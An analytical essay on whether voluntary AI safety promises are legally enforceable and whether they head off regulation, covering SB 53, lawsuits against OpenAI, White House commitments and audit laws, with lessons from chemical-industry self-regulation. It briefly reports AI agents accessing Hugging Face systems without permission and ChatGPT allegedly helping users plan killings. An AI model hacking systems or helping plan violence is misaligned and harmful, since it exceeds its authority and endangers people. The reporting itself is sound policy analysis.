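Suppose a large developer promises to pause training any model that could carry out a catastrophic cyberattack by itself until an outside laboratory has approved its safeguards. A model then gains that ability, and the developer continues training it for three weeks without approval. The possible legal consequences in California depend on where the developer made the promise.

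| | Framework under SB 53 | Voluntary policy | Blog post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is breaking the promise itself unlawful? | Yes | No | No |
| What must the state prove? | The developer did not follow its framework | The policy was likely to mislead the public | The same, and that the post made a factual commitment |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation, with the count open to dispute | $2,500 per violation, with the count open to dispute |
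| How can the developer withdraw? | Publish a new version and its reasons within 30 days | Change the policy | Publish a correction |

If the promise to pause is in the statutory framework, the attorney general needs to prove only that the company didn't pause, not that anyone read the document.

If the requirement is in a voluntary policy, the attorney general has to show that the public was likely to be misled. The present tense would help him, because a policy stating that the company "requires" outside approval was inaccurate on every day of those three weeks. The developer could avoid most of this liability by announcing on the first day that it had dropped the requirement. Deception law would then have nothing more to enforce, because it requires companies to be accurate but does not require them to pause. The attorney general might also try to treat the policy as a framework under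 SB 53, as he could with Anthropic's.

The blog post is the weakest basis for a claim, although its format makes no legal difference. If it appeared alongside a product launch and told customers about the pause rule, it would resemble Nike's letters. If the chief executive had written it two years before the launch to say that the industry should be ready to pause, a court would probably treat it as opinion. Investors who bought shares because of the post could try a securities claim, but they would have to show that the developer did not really intend to pause when it published the post.

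An injured person could use any of the three documents as evidence of what the developer considered a reasonable precaution. A jury would probably give the most weight to a breach of the statutory framework.

### Lawsuits by other states and private groups

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, before California did. It accused them of marketing ChatGPT as safe although it had given users dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan killings, according to the privacy group EPIC (*Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In September, Florida asked the court to bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party (National Law Review, *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*). Eight more states sued in October, filing separately but using the same lawyers and many identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another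 Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

After Florida's September filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The timing suggests litigation can change conduct before a court rules, but OpenAI was also responding to a series of newly discovered incidents.

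On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, filed the first private suit over the Hugging Face attack. The group sued under the Unfair Competition Law, alleging that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking statute. It also cites AB 316, a California law that bars companies from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST seeks a court order against further unauthorised access but is not seeking damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

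The claim does not depend on a false statement, so a developer that had never promised anything could face the same one. LASST's difficulty is proving that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing, because the anti-hacking statute covers people who knowingly access a computer without permission. AB 316 removes one defence but does not establish that knowledge.

LASST must also show that it has the right to sue. Kasky could sue without having lost anything, but in 2004 California's voters limited private suits under the Unfair Competition Law to those who had lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, but only for spending that was not on the lawsuit itself. That condition may be hard for LASST to meet because its work consists largely of litigation.

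On 12 November four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, asking a court to halt development of the most advanced models. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own warnings as evidence. It quotes Altman on AI ending the world and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on a roughly 25% chance that things go very badly. It also quotes the warning in Anthropic's registration statement that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

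### Do these lawsuits punish companies that promise more?

A developer that publishes detailed safety policies gives a prosecutor more to check than one that publishes nothing, and this can make companies say less. The best evidence is Nike's decision, after its 2002 defeat in court, not to publish its next corporate responsibility report, which it blamed on the ruling. The platforms that cut their disinformation commitments before audits began probably made a similar calculation.

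But Nike started publishing again in 2005, when it issued a new report and a list of the factories that made its products, although the California ruling still stood. Its critics and customers had continued to ask about the factories and were not satisfied with silence. AI developers are under similar pressure, and the largest must publish a framework regardless.

Deception law doesn't penalise a company for making an ambitious promise if it keeps the promise or openly withdraws it. California alleges that OpenAI kept telling people it met its own safety standard when it did not. If courts excused such statements, a developer that paid for constant monitoring would gain no advantage over one that only claimed to, and customers would have less reason to believe either.

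The objection is stronger against using broken internal policies as evidence of negligence. A company can avoid deceiving people by being accurate, but it can't avoid every lapse in following a demanding internal rule. If each lapse helped a plaintiff, lawyers would advise developers to write less demanding rules. New York's approach removes that incentive, but it also hides useful evidence from juries. California's compromise, which lets juries see the policy and decide that it required more than reasonable care, seems better suited to a field with few other standards.

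The nonprofits' suit raises a different problem because its evidence consists of candid warnings rather than promises. If a court treated Amodei's 25% estimate as proof that Anthropic's business is unlawful, executives would have good reason to stop giving such estimates, and the public and lawmakers would lose information they need. Companies would still have to disclose serious risks to investors, but their lawyers would word those disclosures cautiously.

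## The White House commitments of 2023 and 2026 and the demand for legislation

California's lawsuit concerns promises that OpenAI allegedly broke, but promises can also have an effect much earlier, while lawmakers are still deciding whether to pass a law. Leading AI developers made joint safety promises at the White House in 2023 and again in 2026, and no federal statute covered the same subjects either time. Such promises may persuade people that a law is unnecessary, or show them what a law could contain.

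### The 2023 commitments

Seven companies made the first set of eight White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. On safety, they promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses, and to share what they learned about risks. On security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments concerned public trust, and included marking AI-generated sound and images and reporting on what models can and can't do.

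The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company whose best model lagged behind its rivals' had little to do. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best one.

The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so nobody presented them as a permanent substitute for law. The Biden administration also said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Ee and O'Brien (2023), in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, wrote that it was not yet clear whether the commitments would be a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

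The executive order Biden issued in October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Nobody revoked the voluntary commitments, so they outlasted the binding rule that followed them. This is weak evidence that the commitments displaced binding rules, because the order ended with a change of president, and Congress had other reasons for not passing a law, including a dispute over whether federal law should override state laws.

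### Did the companies keep their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the companies' conduct with the text of their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from that text. For example, they split the commitment on societal risks into four questions, including whether the company took steps to protect children. A company scored one point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met it, and otherwise zero.

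The average score across the 16 companies was 53%, or about 16 out of 30 points. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six highest scores, all at least 60%, went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched five days after the July 2023 announcement. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full points.

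The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven of them scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned about half the available points.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and a careful company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. Some of the signatories barely develop models. Meta had deliberately published the weights of its main models, so the commitment to protect weights mattered less for it. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores are therefore a better measure of how much outsiders can check than of how safely each company behaves.

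The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything, because it doesn't compare what the companies did before and after making them. Some of what they promised was already normal practice. OpenAI had hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised to do such testing. The automated part of the researchers' search covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, including the months before the commitments.

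Wang and colleagues drew three lessons for future commitments. Governments should specify the goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. Governments should also fit each promise to the companies that can carry it out. Finally, they should make companies publish what they have done, for example in a report six months after signing.

### The accord of September 2026

The Trump administration's first attempt at a voluntary scheme was even harder to check than Biden's. In August 2026 the White House said it had finished the framework for evaluating advanced models that a June executive order had called for. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it.

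Pressure grew in September as companies disclosed more incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Dario Amodei then called for slower development and for federal rules requiring outside audits and permanent evaluators inside the companies. Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit such evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

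The accord that followed on 29 September mentioned neither slower development nor permanent evaluators. Trump, Amodei and Musk signed it, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. All of the executives' companies except xAI had made the 2023 commitments. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

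The one-page text describes four layers of controls and audits, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking other systems.
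2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company acts on them.

Some of these promises are worded so weakly that companies would find it hard to break them. A former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, examined the wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. That sentence remains true even if a company sincerely believes it should hire an auditor but never does. The word "will" appears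 only near the end, where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce, and no government lawyer would accept "believe" and "should" in one.

That reading is a little too harsh. The signatories also said in their closing lines that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires these steps. Because this states an intention, a company that never intended to take the steps could face a deception claim.

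The accord is vaguer than the 2023 commitments about what companies must do, and it contains nothing on marking AI-generated content, protecting weights or reporting publicly. But it calls for an outsider to judge whether a company's safeguards work as a whole, and for directors to receive the results. The 2023 commitments included neither, though the companies did promise that outsiders would test their models by attacking them. By the standards of Wang and colleagues, the accord is still imprecise, and the public still can't verify compliance, because the companies don't have to publish the audits.

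It is also unclear how much the companies added to what they were already doing. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, they were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised them before.

### California's audit laws

Twenty days before the accord, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on independent auditors, the kind of outsider the accord relies on. SB 813 (chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes) lets the state designate qualified auditors as independent verification organisations. AB 1405 (chapter 178) creates a public register of AI auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Audits remain optional for developers, despite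 the article's headline.

The table compares the accord's audit clause with the two statutes. The statutes are quoted or summarised from GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), with further details from Mondaq.

| Words of the accord | What the accord leaves open | What California's laws provide |
|---|---|---|
| "partner with" | Who chooses and pays the auditor | The developer may choose and pay. A state-designated auditor may not accept pay that depends on the result. |
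| "an independent" | What independence means | Auditors may not have interests that would impair their objectivity, or review their own earlier work. |
| "external auditor or evaluator" | What qualifications the auditor needs | Auditors must register from 2029. They may also seek designation, which requires technical expertise. |
| "independent assessments" | The method and the form of the report | A written report must give the scope, the results and the supporting evidence. Auditors keep records for ten years. |
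| "operating as intended" | Whose intentions count, presumably the company's | Auditors assess the controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. |

The California laws may not apply to an accord audit, because they cover only audits of controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law", and the accord is not state law. But SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an auditor who tests controls described in a framework is probably conducting a covered audit. From 2029, it will be illegal for an unregistered person to do this in California. The state could then closely regulate the auditor even though the developer's voluntary promise to hire one may be unenforceable.

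If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is also relevant to the case but not conclusive. The EU's code of practice for AI models has a similar status. A developer that promised an audit under the accord therefore has a practical reason to choose an auditor who meets California's standards.

SB 813 became weaker in the legislature. According to a letter from BSA, a software trade association, amendments made on 24 August removed a proposed state commission on AI safety and provisions for minimum safety standards, and clarified that developers don't have to hire an auditor. BSA welcomed the changes and argued that companies' own impact assessments could encourage responsible development without the problems of third-party audits. In a press release, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, now calls the amended bill a "voluntary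 flexible framework".

California did require independent child safety audits of companion chatbot operators in SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). Families had already sued over harm to children, and social media companies had just paid heavily to settle similar claims. The legislature was apparently willing to impose audits where there were already identifiable victims, but was more cautious about frontier models.

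On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to bring some of the deadlines in the audit laws forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing state-designated auditors inside frontier AI companies and of a government-verified "kill switch" for shutting down a system. When the six companies promised outside audits at the White House, California was already preparing to require them. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

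### Flexible, toothless or a start

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, assessed the accord most favourably. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. He argues for flexible commitments enforced by the FTC, although he thinks other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Supporters can fairly point out that auditors can change their methods faster than Congress can amend a statute.

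This plan depends on a promise firm enough for the FTC to enforce. The commission can act against a company that falsely claims to have had an independent audit, but it would struggle to act against one for believing that it should have an audit. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but did not mention the commission, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The proposal would work much better if each company also published a dated statement of which auditor it had hired and what that auditor would examine.

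The National Law Review focused more on the accord as a model for legislation. Banks and listed companies already use the same structure, in which managers run the controls, an internal team tests them, an outside auditor tests them again and the board oversees the results. A law could require this structure and leave the technical details to companies and auditors. The auditors would also need rules on qualifications, access and publication, which the accord does not contain.

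The psychologist Gary Marcus summarised the accord as an agreement "not to be regulated". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called it "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety for themselves and sets no consequences for breaking it. Luiza Jarovsky, who studies AI governance, noted that it defines neither "alignment" nor "robust internal controls". Representative Ro Khanna welcomed independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). His proposal addresses the accord's biggest weakness, because an auditor who reports only to the board can't warn anyone else if the board does nothing.

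Two signatories described the work as unfinished. Zuckerberg said "this is a start" and wrote online that audits should give people more confidence in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Amodei said that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion". He had asked for binding rules two weeks earlier, so his signature is poor evidence that he had come to prefer voluntary ones. He may have thought a weak agreement was better than none while the president opposed legislation.

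### What Congress and the states did next

Congress had passed no law in response by early December. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the White House meeting, said technology had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete and consensus was "elusive". Some members had introduced bills with mandatory safeguards, but Johnson preferred voluntary commitments, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster".

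In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's AI task force. They asked for strong security standards for autonomous agents and faster use of AI to defend important infrastructure. Their letter shows that the accord had not satisfied either senator, though they asked for White House action and did not threaten legislation.

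The administration meanwhile made the accord more specific. The task force and the developers agreed that companies would set up their internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and their internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding, but nobody has said what happens to a company that misses one. After the December deadline, a journalist or a senator can at least ask each company to name its evaluator.

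The states didn't slow down after the accord. The next day, 30 September, Newsom signed SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). He had also called for robust national rules when he signed the audit laws. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Most of this activity had begun before the accord, so it mainly shows that the accord didn't persuade state officials to stop.

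In November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and seven other developers joined Canada, France and four other countries in the Paris call for AI safety and security. They agreed to allow some independent testing of their models and to shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta, which had signed the White House accord, did not join.

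In the United Kingdom, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation drafted after King Charles III invited developers to a meeting in Scotland. The companies promised models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control. LaCasse reported on 4 December that it was unclear how binding the principles were.

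Congress may become more active in January, when Democrats take control. Anthropic and OpenAI, which signed the accord, have published proposals for regulation, and Bill Gates has asked lawmakers to create a separate AI regulator. The signatories' continued proposals suggest that the accord has not removed the pressure for a law.

### How a promise can head off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), a paper about pollution by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, sets out economists' standard explanation of why companies might improve voluntarily to avoid regulation. In its model, firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily, and the public then decides whether to organise and press for a law. If people organise, they and the firms compete to influence the government, which sets a compulsory standard. Firms can prevent this by cleaning up just enough that campaigning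 for a law is no longer worth the time and money.

A simplified version shows how this works. Let *L* be what a law would be worth to the public, *V* what the firms' voluntary improvement is worth, *C* the cost of a campaign and *q* the chance that it succeeds. If a law would replace the voluntary improvement, campaigning pays only when

*q* × (*L* − *V*) > *C*.

The firms therefore need to offer at least *L* − *C*/*q*. Suppose that a law would be worth 100 to the public.

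| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Cost of the campaign | Least the firms must offer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 70 |
| 50% | 30 | 40 |
| 50% | 45 | 10 |
| 30% | 30 | 0 |

If a public campaign costing 30 is certain to produce a law worth 100 to the public, firms must offer voluntary improvements worth 70 to prevent the campaign. The public is then as well off as if it had campaigned, and the firms avoid the additional clean-up the law would have required and the cost of lobbying. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identified conditions under which such voluntary improvements leave everyone at least as well off, once the costs of influencing policy are included.

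As the chance of a law falls, the firms can offer less. At 30% they don't need to offer anything, because campaigning for a law wouldn't be worth the cost even without an offer. This fits the federal situation in September 2026, when the president opposed legislation and the Speaker of the House saw no consensus. The model would predict a weak promise, which is what the companies made. It doesn't explain why they promised anything at all, unless they were also worried about the states, the courts, their customers or the next Congress.

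The paper's data on toxic emissions in the United States indicate that the threat of a law leads firms to improve voluntarily. Firms reduced their emissions more where conservation groups had more members, and so where regulation was a more serious threat. The data don't show the other half of the theory, that the improvement then prevents the law.

The model's result also depends on the public knowing what the voluntary improvement is worth. Suppose that, in the second row of the table, people believe a promise is worth 40 when it is really worth 10. They decide not to campaign and end up with 10. If they had known the truth, they would have campaigned and ended up with 25 on average: the 10 they already had, plus an even chance of gaining another 90, minus the cost of 30. This mistake is more likely with AI than with smoke, because the quality of a confidential safety audit is harder to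 measure, and that is the best economic argument for publishing the audits.

A firm that has cleaned up its factory has usually paid for equipment that it will keep using, but an AI developer can drop a promise to hire an auditor at almost no cost, perhaps after the public has lost interest. The accord can protect the public in the way the model describes only if a campaign for a law could restart quickly once a company broke its promise.

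### Experiments on support for regulation

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested the other half of the theory in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), with experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. They told participants about voluntary programmes and asked whether they still wanted a law. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

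The results for activists and officials matter most. Many voters know little about any particular regulation, and a survey can easily move their opinions. Activists and officials turn demands into law, and they might be expected to notice when a programme is modest.

In *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021), Dennis Kolcava, Lukas Rudolph and Thomas Bernauer found that companies' own initiatives could weaken Swiss citizens' support for a law regulating what companies do in other countries. Swiss voters had decided a proposal on this subject in November 2020. It won 50.7% of the vote and failed only because most of the cantons rejected it. A small shift in opinion could decide a vote that close.

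These experiments give good reason to expect that a voluntary promise can reduce demand for regulation, but the White House accord probably had a weaker effect than the promises they studied. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign it, so it lacked the full participation that had the greatest effect in the experiments. Many people also heard about it alongside news that gave them reason to doubt it. On the same day, a nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and The New York Times reported that the company had ignored staff warnings about security months before the attack. That week OpenAI also said that it would not release its newest model because of safety concerns. Participants in an experiment usually read about a voluntary programme without such news.

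The experiments measure what people say shortly after reading a description, so they can't show how long the effect lasts or whether a legislator would have voted differently. They also can't show what this accord did, because nobody knows how Congress would have acted without it. Johnson and Trump had other reasons to resist legislation and might have resisted it just as firmly if the companies had promised nothing.

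### Polls and the evidence that promises help

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 22 September 2026, three-quarters of Americans said that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The 2023 commitments and the companies' published safety frameworks had not reassured most people. The poll came out a week before the accord, so it can't show the accord's effect. Its question was also about the companies rather than legislation, and some people may distrust AI developers without trusting Congress to regulate them. In a 2025 Gallup poll that addressed regulation more directly, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

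A later poll wouldn't settle the matter either, because the lawsuits and newly disclosed incidents could raise support for regulation even if the accord itself reduced it. A survey could isolate the accord's effect by describing it to a randomly chosen half of respondents and comparing the two halves' support for a specific bill. Ideally, it would also tell some of those respondents that the accord has no penalties, since its critics and supporters disagree largely about whether people notice this.

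There is also evidence that voluntary commitments help bring about laws. California made voluntary safety frameworks a legal requirement in SB 53, and Illinois went further by requiring audits of them from 2028. Legislators can borrow wording that companies have already accepted, which makes it harder for those companies to call a similar law unworkable. A member of Congress who proposes compulsory outside audits can also quote to the accord's six signatories its line about codifying its steps.

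The 2023 commitments probably didn't cause Biden's executive order on AI, although the order came about three months later. When the White House announced the commitments, it also said it was preparing the order.

Whether voluntary commitments help or hinder legislation seems to depend largely on who has the power to act on them. California's legislators were willing to regulate and used the companies' commitments as a draft for legislation. In Washington, the president and the Speaker preferred self-regulation, and the accord gave them something to offer voters five weeks before the midterm elections. The next Congress will be a better test, because its majority may want to legislate and will have the same text to work from.

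## Voluntary pollution and safety programmes among regulated US firms

AI developers made their first joint promises only in 2023, so there has been little time to measure how such promises affect conduct. The record is much longer for American factories, many of which have joined voluntary environmental programmes since the late 1980s while already subject to environmental law. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected data on their pollution throughout.

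The figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory. Since 1987, manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees have had to report their releases of listed chemicals if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of one in a year, or otherwise use more than 10,000 pounds. The inventory requires only disclosure, and limits on pollution come from other statutes, such as the Clean Air Act, which requires large emitters of hazardous air pollutants to match the technology of the best plants in their category.

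Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. If mostly clean companies join, the programme will look effective even if it changed nothing, while a useful programme can look like a failure if companies with bad records join to improve their image. Economists call this self-selection, and much of their disagreement about these programmes comes from how they deal with it.

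### Responsible Care

American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the failures of careless ones. The industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made the programme a condition of membership.

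Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000) pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes specified what companies should do but not what they should achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because competition law often restricts the penalties rivals can impose on one another.

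The codes had no legal force. But if a member was sued after an accident, it could cite its participation as evidence that it had followed accepted practice and so had not been negligent. Membership could therefore protect a company that had changed very little.

### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the level they estimated to be normal for its size and sector.

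The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, and they were dirtier than others in their sectors. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members. Non-members sped up after the programme began, while members continued at their old pace.

King and Lenox dealt with self-selection by running a second test, a fixed-effects model, which removes any permanent difference between companies. In this test, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, the test relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore concluded that the programme had probably not helped, but were cautious about saying that it had done harm. They also considered an innocent explanation, that members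 reported their emissions more carefully than other companies and so looked dirtier at the start than they really were.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought the second test was weak for another reason. King and Lenox had estimated changes in plant size partly from unreliable production figures that companies reported to the EPA. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

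Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with self-selection differently, by looking for things that would make a company more likely to join but would not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Responsible Care then becomes cheaper for Dow to join, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If membership reduces pollution, plants like the one in Louisiana should become cleaner. They also used companies' membership of the trade association before 1989, when membership involved no environmental promise.

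In an early version of the study, members' pollution per employee was about 20% higher than that of similar plants, after adjusting for size and sector. Correcting for self-selection reduced the gap to between 3% and 5%, too small to distinguish from zero, so most of the difference came from which plants joined. In the version published in 2013, which covered more plants, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

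The estimate changed too much between versions to be precise. The method also assumes that plants in the same company don't learn from one another. If Dow applied in Louisiana what its engineers had discovered in New Jersey, the comparison would wrongly attribute any resulting improvement to the programme. That error would make Responsible Care look better than it was, but neither version found that it reduced pollution.

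### Accidents and reputation

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year.

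The smaller estimate is easier to believe, because a programme without inspections or penalties is unlikely to have prevented two-thirds of accidents. But membership may well have helped somewhat, because companies exchanged advice through Responsible Care. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so managers have more reason to use advice on preventing one than advice on cutting routine emissions, which mostly harm other people.

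Responsible Care may also have improved the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis in the industry, and that this harm decreased after the companies created their self-regulatory body. Outsiders seem to have become more willing to treat an accident as one company's fault. Any who took membership as a sign of lower pollution were probably mistaken.

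### What outside certification changed

The association changed the programme after King and Lenox published their results. In 2002 its representative responded to the criticism by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member had to obtain outside certification. King later wrote that a federal report credited the research with helping the programme achieve its promise (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

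Later evidence does not support that credit. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members and non-members before and after certification became compulsory and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

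| Study | Outcome | Plants and years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Toxic emissions | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Members improved more slowly, with no significant gap in the stricter test |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013 version) | Toxic emissions | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | 15.9% higher because of membership |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Accidents | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer a year per 100 plants |
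| Vidovic and colleagues | Emissions after certification | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | No discernible effect |
| Li and colleagues | Accidents after certification | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | No significant effect |

Some members may have prepared for certification before 2005, so a comparison that starts in that year would miss part of their improvement. The more likely explanation is that certifiers examined how a company managed its environmental work, not whether its emissions fell. A company with an excellent management system could therefore be certified even if its environmental goals were undemanding.

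The AI audits in the White House accord and the Illinois law could have the same weakness, since they also assess a company against controls or a framework it wrote itself. Outsiders could discover that Responsible Care's certificates made little difference only because the law already required every plant, member or not, to report its emissions, and AI developers report nothing comparable.

The American nuclear industry had a stronger arrangement than the chemical industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, reactor operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged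 the institute highly successful at reducing risk. The institute also had the advantages of fewer members than the chemical industry's programme and regulation that limited competition between them. AI developers are also few, but they compete as fiercely as chemical companies do.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 high-priority toxic chemicals. It set national goals of a 33% cut from 1988 levels by the end of 1992 and a 50% cut by the end of 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. The law obliged them to report their releases but not to make these cuts, and the EPA couldn't punish a company that fell short. The programme improved on Responsible Care in one respect, because anyone could use public data to check progress against its numerical targets and deadlines. Releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of the goal.

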